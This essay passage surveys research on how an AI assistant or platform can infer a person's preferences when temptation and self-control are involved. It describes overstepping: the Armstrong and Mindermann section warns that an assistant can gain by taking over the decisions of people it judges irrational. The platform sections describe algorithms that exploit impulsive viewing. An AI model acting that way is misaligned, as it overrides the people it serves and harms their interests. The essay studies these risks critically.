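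Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that this problem is general. Even if the learner knows how the person discounts and has unlimited data, it generally can't recover enough about their preferences to find the best plan under exponential discounting. In the paper's example, joining a gym costs 1 unit, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefit in the period after that is 30. The person gives successive periods weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On the day of joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person joins and then goes home, a sophisticated one never joins, and a "resolute" one joins, sticks to the original plan and exercises.

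An order placed in advance would let the learner tell the two brownie eaters apart, but only if it assumes that an apple is worth the same however the person came to eat it. Skalse and Abate let the reward for the same act differ between situations, and the learner then can't tell the two apart. The assumption of equal worth is reasonable under present bias but false under temptation preferences, where eating the apple is worth 10 when nothing else is available and 7 when the brownie is there.

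Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) give conditions under which an automated investment adviser can infer a client's tastes and time preference from the client's spending and investment plan. However, the client in their model measures every delay from a fixed starting date and carries out the original plan, so the adviser never has to interpret a lapse.

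Under temptation preferences, a learner can infer only *u* + *v* from choices from a menu. With the same randomness as before, a resister whose totals are 10 for the apple and 7 for the brownie eats the apple at 95 percent of lunches, from which the learner can infer the gap of 3. To find the gap in *u*, it needs to know what the person would choose or give up before lunch. If they would give up 3 units to have the brownie removed, the self-control cost is 3, so the apple's *u* is 3 + 3 = 6 units higher than the brownie's.

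Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, separate the two quantities with ratings instead of menus. In their design for a recommender system, each film or video has an enrichment value and a temptation value, corresponding to *u* and *v*. Both values affect people's choices and ratings, but enrichment gets more weight in ratings. Suppose the weight on *u* is one-half in choices and three-quarters in ratings, with the rest on *v*. If the brownie scores 3.5 in choices and 3.75 in ratings, the only values that fit both scores are a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 3.

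In simulations, recommendations based on this method gave users more enrichment than those based on clicks or ratings alone. The test with real film ratings also used simulated clicks. The method has two gaps for a resister. People rate only what they consume, so someone who always refuses the brownie never rates it, and the system would have to estimate that rating from their other ratings and from other users. Anwar and colleagues also count only the enrichment from what people consume, so the system would score {apple, brownie} and {apple} equally for someone who always eats the apple.

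When self-control costs are convex, as in the dual-self model, a person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on the menu, as in the earlier example where adding cake reversed the choice between an apple and a muffin. A learner should therefore record the whole menu and whatever else demanded the person's self-control or attention at the time. Online platforms have a record of what they displayed but rarely of what else the user could have been doing. Anwar and colleagues assume that a platform can tell when someone leaves for another activity, but not which one. With convex costs, a tempting alternative off the screen could change which video the person picks.

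### Four patterns at lunch

The table shows what an assistant committed to one model should conclude from each of four patterns, and what it should offer. In the first two, nobody has asked the person about the menu. In the third, the person asks in advance for the brownie to be removed, but the cook forgets. In the fourth, they turn down a free offer to remove it.

| Observed pattern | Present bias, known β | Temptation preferences | Convex dual-self costs |
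|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the apple | The brownie does no harm. Offer nothing. | The apple has the higher *u* + *v*, but resisting may be a strain. Offer removal. | The same, but only for this menu. Offer removal and check again if the menu changes. |
| Takes the brownie | They have a β below 0.5 or like brownies better. Offer an order placed in advance. | The brownie has the higher *u* + *v*. Offer a choice between menus in advance. | Resisting may have cost too much on this menu. Offer a less tempting menu, chosen the evening before. |
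| Takes the apple but asks for the brownie's removal | They expected to give in and were wrong. Show them their record. | They are a resister. Remove the brownie. | They are a resister. Remove the brownie and anything as tempting. |
| Keeps the brownie available and takes the apple | They expected to take the apple. Leave the menu alone. | The brownie doesn't tempt them, or they want flexibility. Leave the menu alone. | The same, unless they were already tempted when asked. Ask again the evening before. |

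The models conflict most in the third row. An assistant that assumes present bias treats the request as a forecast of lapses and checks it against the record. Suppose the person has eaten the apple at all 200 lunches where the brownie was on offer. A common rule of thumb puts the chance of a lapse at the next lunch at 1 in 202, so removing the brownie seems worth 6/202, or about 0.03 units. To a resister it is worth 3 units, a hundred times as much. The assistant might reassure the person that they don't need the help.

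The same mistake can distort the assistant's estimate of how much the person likes apples. Suppose it knows that β is 0.7 and that the brownie gives 6 more units of pleasure at lunch. If it takes a resister's request to mean that they would eat the brownie, it will conclude that the brownie's later disadvantage is less than 6/0.7, or about 8.6 units. It will then put the apple's long-run advantage below 2.6 units, when the true value is 6. Beth's detour raises the same problem. In Evans and colleagues' program, her longer walk puts an upper limit on how much she prefers the cafe, because with a stronger preference she could have walked straight past the doughnuts. If she could have walked past but would have hated it, the detour implies no such limit.

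Assuming a self-control cost can also lead to mistakes. A person in the first row may never have been tempted, and a person in the fourth may want the brownie for occasional days when they skip breakfast, or may value resisting it. Removing the brownie unasked wouldn't help the person in the first row and could make the person in the fourth worse off. An assistant that is unsure which model is right can limit both errors by offering to remove the brownie and making the removal easy to reverse.

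### Platforms that learn from impulsive use

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how an online platform could make its users worse off even if it wanted only to please them. They give the example of a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. This is kind if the guest loves chips, but not if the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

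In one model of platform use, an impulsive self sometimes moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, a forward-looking self decides whether to stay. Suppose each item takes time worth 1 unit and gives 2 units of value until the user has had enough, which happens after five items on average. Without the impulsive self, the user would watch five items, for a net gain of 5 units. If impulse keeps them watching for another three on average, they watch eight items and gain only 2 units. If better content made them want all eight, they would also watch eight items but gain 8 units. A platform that measured only session length couldn't tell these last two cases apart.

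If the feed becomes compulsive enough to add five unwanted items to a visit, the user gains nothing, and beyond that point they stop visiting. A platform that kept making its feed more compulsive would therefore see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users about unwanted time, tracking how many people visit as well as how long they stay, and adding breaks to the feed. A break gives the forward-looking self a chance to leave, so if many users leave at breaks, impulse was probably keeping them there. It is also a warning sign if more people choose to add breaks as sessions get longer. These methods detect unwanted use, so they would almost entirely miss someone who finds it a strain to ignore a row of suggested videos but never opens one. Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no cost of resisting, so it would also give a platform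 no reason to look for such people.

Users can try to train the algorithm to show them what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies people who can decide whether to start watching something but not when to stop. If a tempting video holds them for ten minutes on average and a more valuable one for four, an algorithm that maximises viewing time shows the tempting one. To change that, they have to refuse it more than 60 percent of the time, which means giving up whatever enjoyment it offers. This is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and the others end up serving the algorithm's objective.

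A small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click with no other function, makes steering much easier because users can show that they don't want something without having to refuse it so often. The request to the cook similarly gives an assistant information that a record of lunches lacks. Shirali notes that common methods for training chatbots on human approval assume that people's choices match their interests, so the problem isn't limited to video feeds.

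### Inferring preferences and irrationality together

A learner can't avoid choosing a model of temptation by inferring a person's preferences and irrationality together from data alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this inference requires further assumptions. They describe a person as a set of preferences combined with a planner, the process that turns those preferences into behaviour. For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences.

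Someone who eats an apple at lunch every day for a year may prefer apples and choose what they like most. They may instead prefer brownies but always choose what they like least, or they may have no preferences and eat apples out of habit. All three explanations fit the past year's lunches equally well and make the same predictions about future ones.

Favouring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't help here. Reversing both the preferences and the planner produces an account almost exactly as simple as the original. The assumption that people want whatever they do is also very simple, because it adds almost nothing to a description of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a real person to be more complicated, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. They argue for this last step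 informally and don't prove it.

The result also applies to choices between menus, because a request to remove the brownie is itself behaviour. Someone who always acts against their own preferences would ask for its removal because they wanted to eat it. The learner therefore has to assume that people usually ask in advance for what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since observation alone can't establish them. The rival models of temptation share this assumption and differ on narrower questions, such as whether an apple is worth less when there is a brownie beside it. Evidence can bear on those questions once the learner assumes that the request reflects what the person wants.

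Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a learner can gain by taking over a person's decisions if it maximises the preferences it has inferred and considers the person irrational. An assistant that attributed a β of 0.4 to everyone who ate brownies would expect to gain 6 units from each brownie it took away, and would expect people to object at lunch. Their framework has no term for a person's interest in making their own decisions, so a designer would have to add one.

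### People who are still changing

The methods described so far treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed each one.

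If an observer knows only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best but not how much better it is. Predicting that the person's last choice is their favourite does nearly as well as the person does. If the person keeps choosing somewhat randomly but picks better options more often, the observer can also estimate how much better one option is than another from how often the person picks each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that these estimates approach the true values as the person learns.

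An assistant at lunch needs those sizes to weigh the benefit of removing a brownie against the drawbacks. It can't infer them from the lunches of someone who has settled on the apple every day. The theorems also don't cover temptation, which gives the person something else to learn. A newcomer to the canteen may not ask for the brownie to be removed until they have found out how hard it is to refuse. If they first ask in March, their preferences may be the same as in January, but an assistant that assumed they had always known how hard brownies were to refuse would infer that brownies had become more tempting.

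An assistant can also change a person's preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people have several layers of preference, from immediate wants to lasting values, and that AI systems help to shape all of them. They propose that a system should pursue a person's well-being only if it limits the conflict it causes between these layers over time, changes the person's preferences neither too much nor too fast, and produces a result the person would endorse afterwards.

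The limit on conflict comes closest to counting the strain of resisting. If the apple has the higher *u* and the brownie the higher *v*, two layers disagree as long as both are on the menu, even if the person always eats the apple. Kanwal and Tran mention commitment as one way to reduce such conflict. But the disagreement may not be unpleasant, and the rule would count it even against someone who takes pride in resisting.

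Later endorsement is a weak test by itself. Someone whose assistant hid every brownie for a year might lose the taste for them and be glad of it, but someone served brownies daily might come to love them and be just as glad. The limit on influence is meant to catch such cases by comparing the person with how they would have developed under some baseline. So far the proposal is a framework without an algorithm or a test. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure conflict and which baseline to use, and an assistant would need both before it could decide what to serve for lunch.

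### Questions that would separate the models

An assistant can learn more by asking than by watching, if it sometimes observes what happens when the person doesn't get what they asked for. Suppose someone asked the evening before for the brownie to be removed. The table gives the expected answers from three people who all predict their own choices correctly. The middle column describes someone whose β varies from day to day, so they give in half the time, without strain. The resister's temptation isn't affected by anything that happens after lunch.

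| Question or observation | Present bias, β of 0.4 | Random lapses | Resister |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the brownie stayed for ten lunches, how often would you eat it? | 10 times | About 5 times | Never |
| How much would you give up to have it removed? | Up to 6 units | Up to 3 units | Up to 3 units |
| Would a fine for eating it, payable later, do instead? | Yes | Partly | No |
| What do they eat if the brownie stays anyway? | Brownie | Each about half the time | Apple |

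The second question can't distinguish the last two people, who may rank every menu identically. The last row can, but only if the brownie sometimes stays on the menu. The assistant could borrow the method of Toussaert's experiment, in which chance decided whether subjects got the menu they had asked for. With the person's agreement, it might ignore one request in ten, chosen at random. Out of 50 requests, about five would lead to a lunch with the brownie on offer. Someone who gives in half the time has only about a 3 percent chance of eating the apple at all five lunches, so five apples would be fairly strong evidence that the person is a resister.

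Learning this way leaves a resister worse off by 3 units for each ignored request, or 15 over the 50 lunches. Ruling out rarer lapses takes longer, because someone who gives in one time in ten would still eat five apples in a row 59 percent of the time. The assistant would have to ignore 29 requests without the person choosing a brownie to bring that chance below 5 percent. So it would make sense for the assistant to stop the random refusals early and accept some uncertainty about occasional lapses.

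The person should make the request before they are tempted, and should know by lunchtime that the brownie is staying and that their choice will count. Reddinger's results suggest that temptation is weaker when a choice may not take effect, so holding the draw after lunch could make the person look better at resisting than they are.

A control question would help identify people who agree to whatever the assistant suggests, as some of the gym members seem to have done when they accepted opposite contracts. For example, the assistant could also offer to remove a plain sandwich that tempts nobody. If the person accepts that offer just as readily, their request about the brownie is weak evidence of temptation.

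Random refusals are suitable when the request is about brownies, but not when a recovering alcoholic asks an assistant to keep alcohol out of a grocery order. One lapse could do more harm than the information is worth, and under any of these models the request is reason enough to leave the alcohol out. The assistant would have to rely on the person's answers to the first three questions, and might never find out whether it had prevented a relapse or spared them an evening of resisting temptation.
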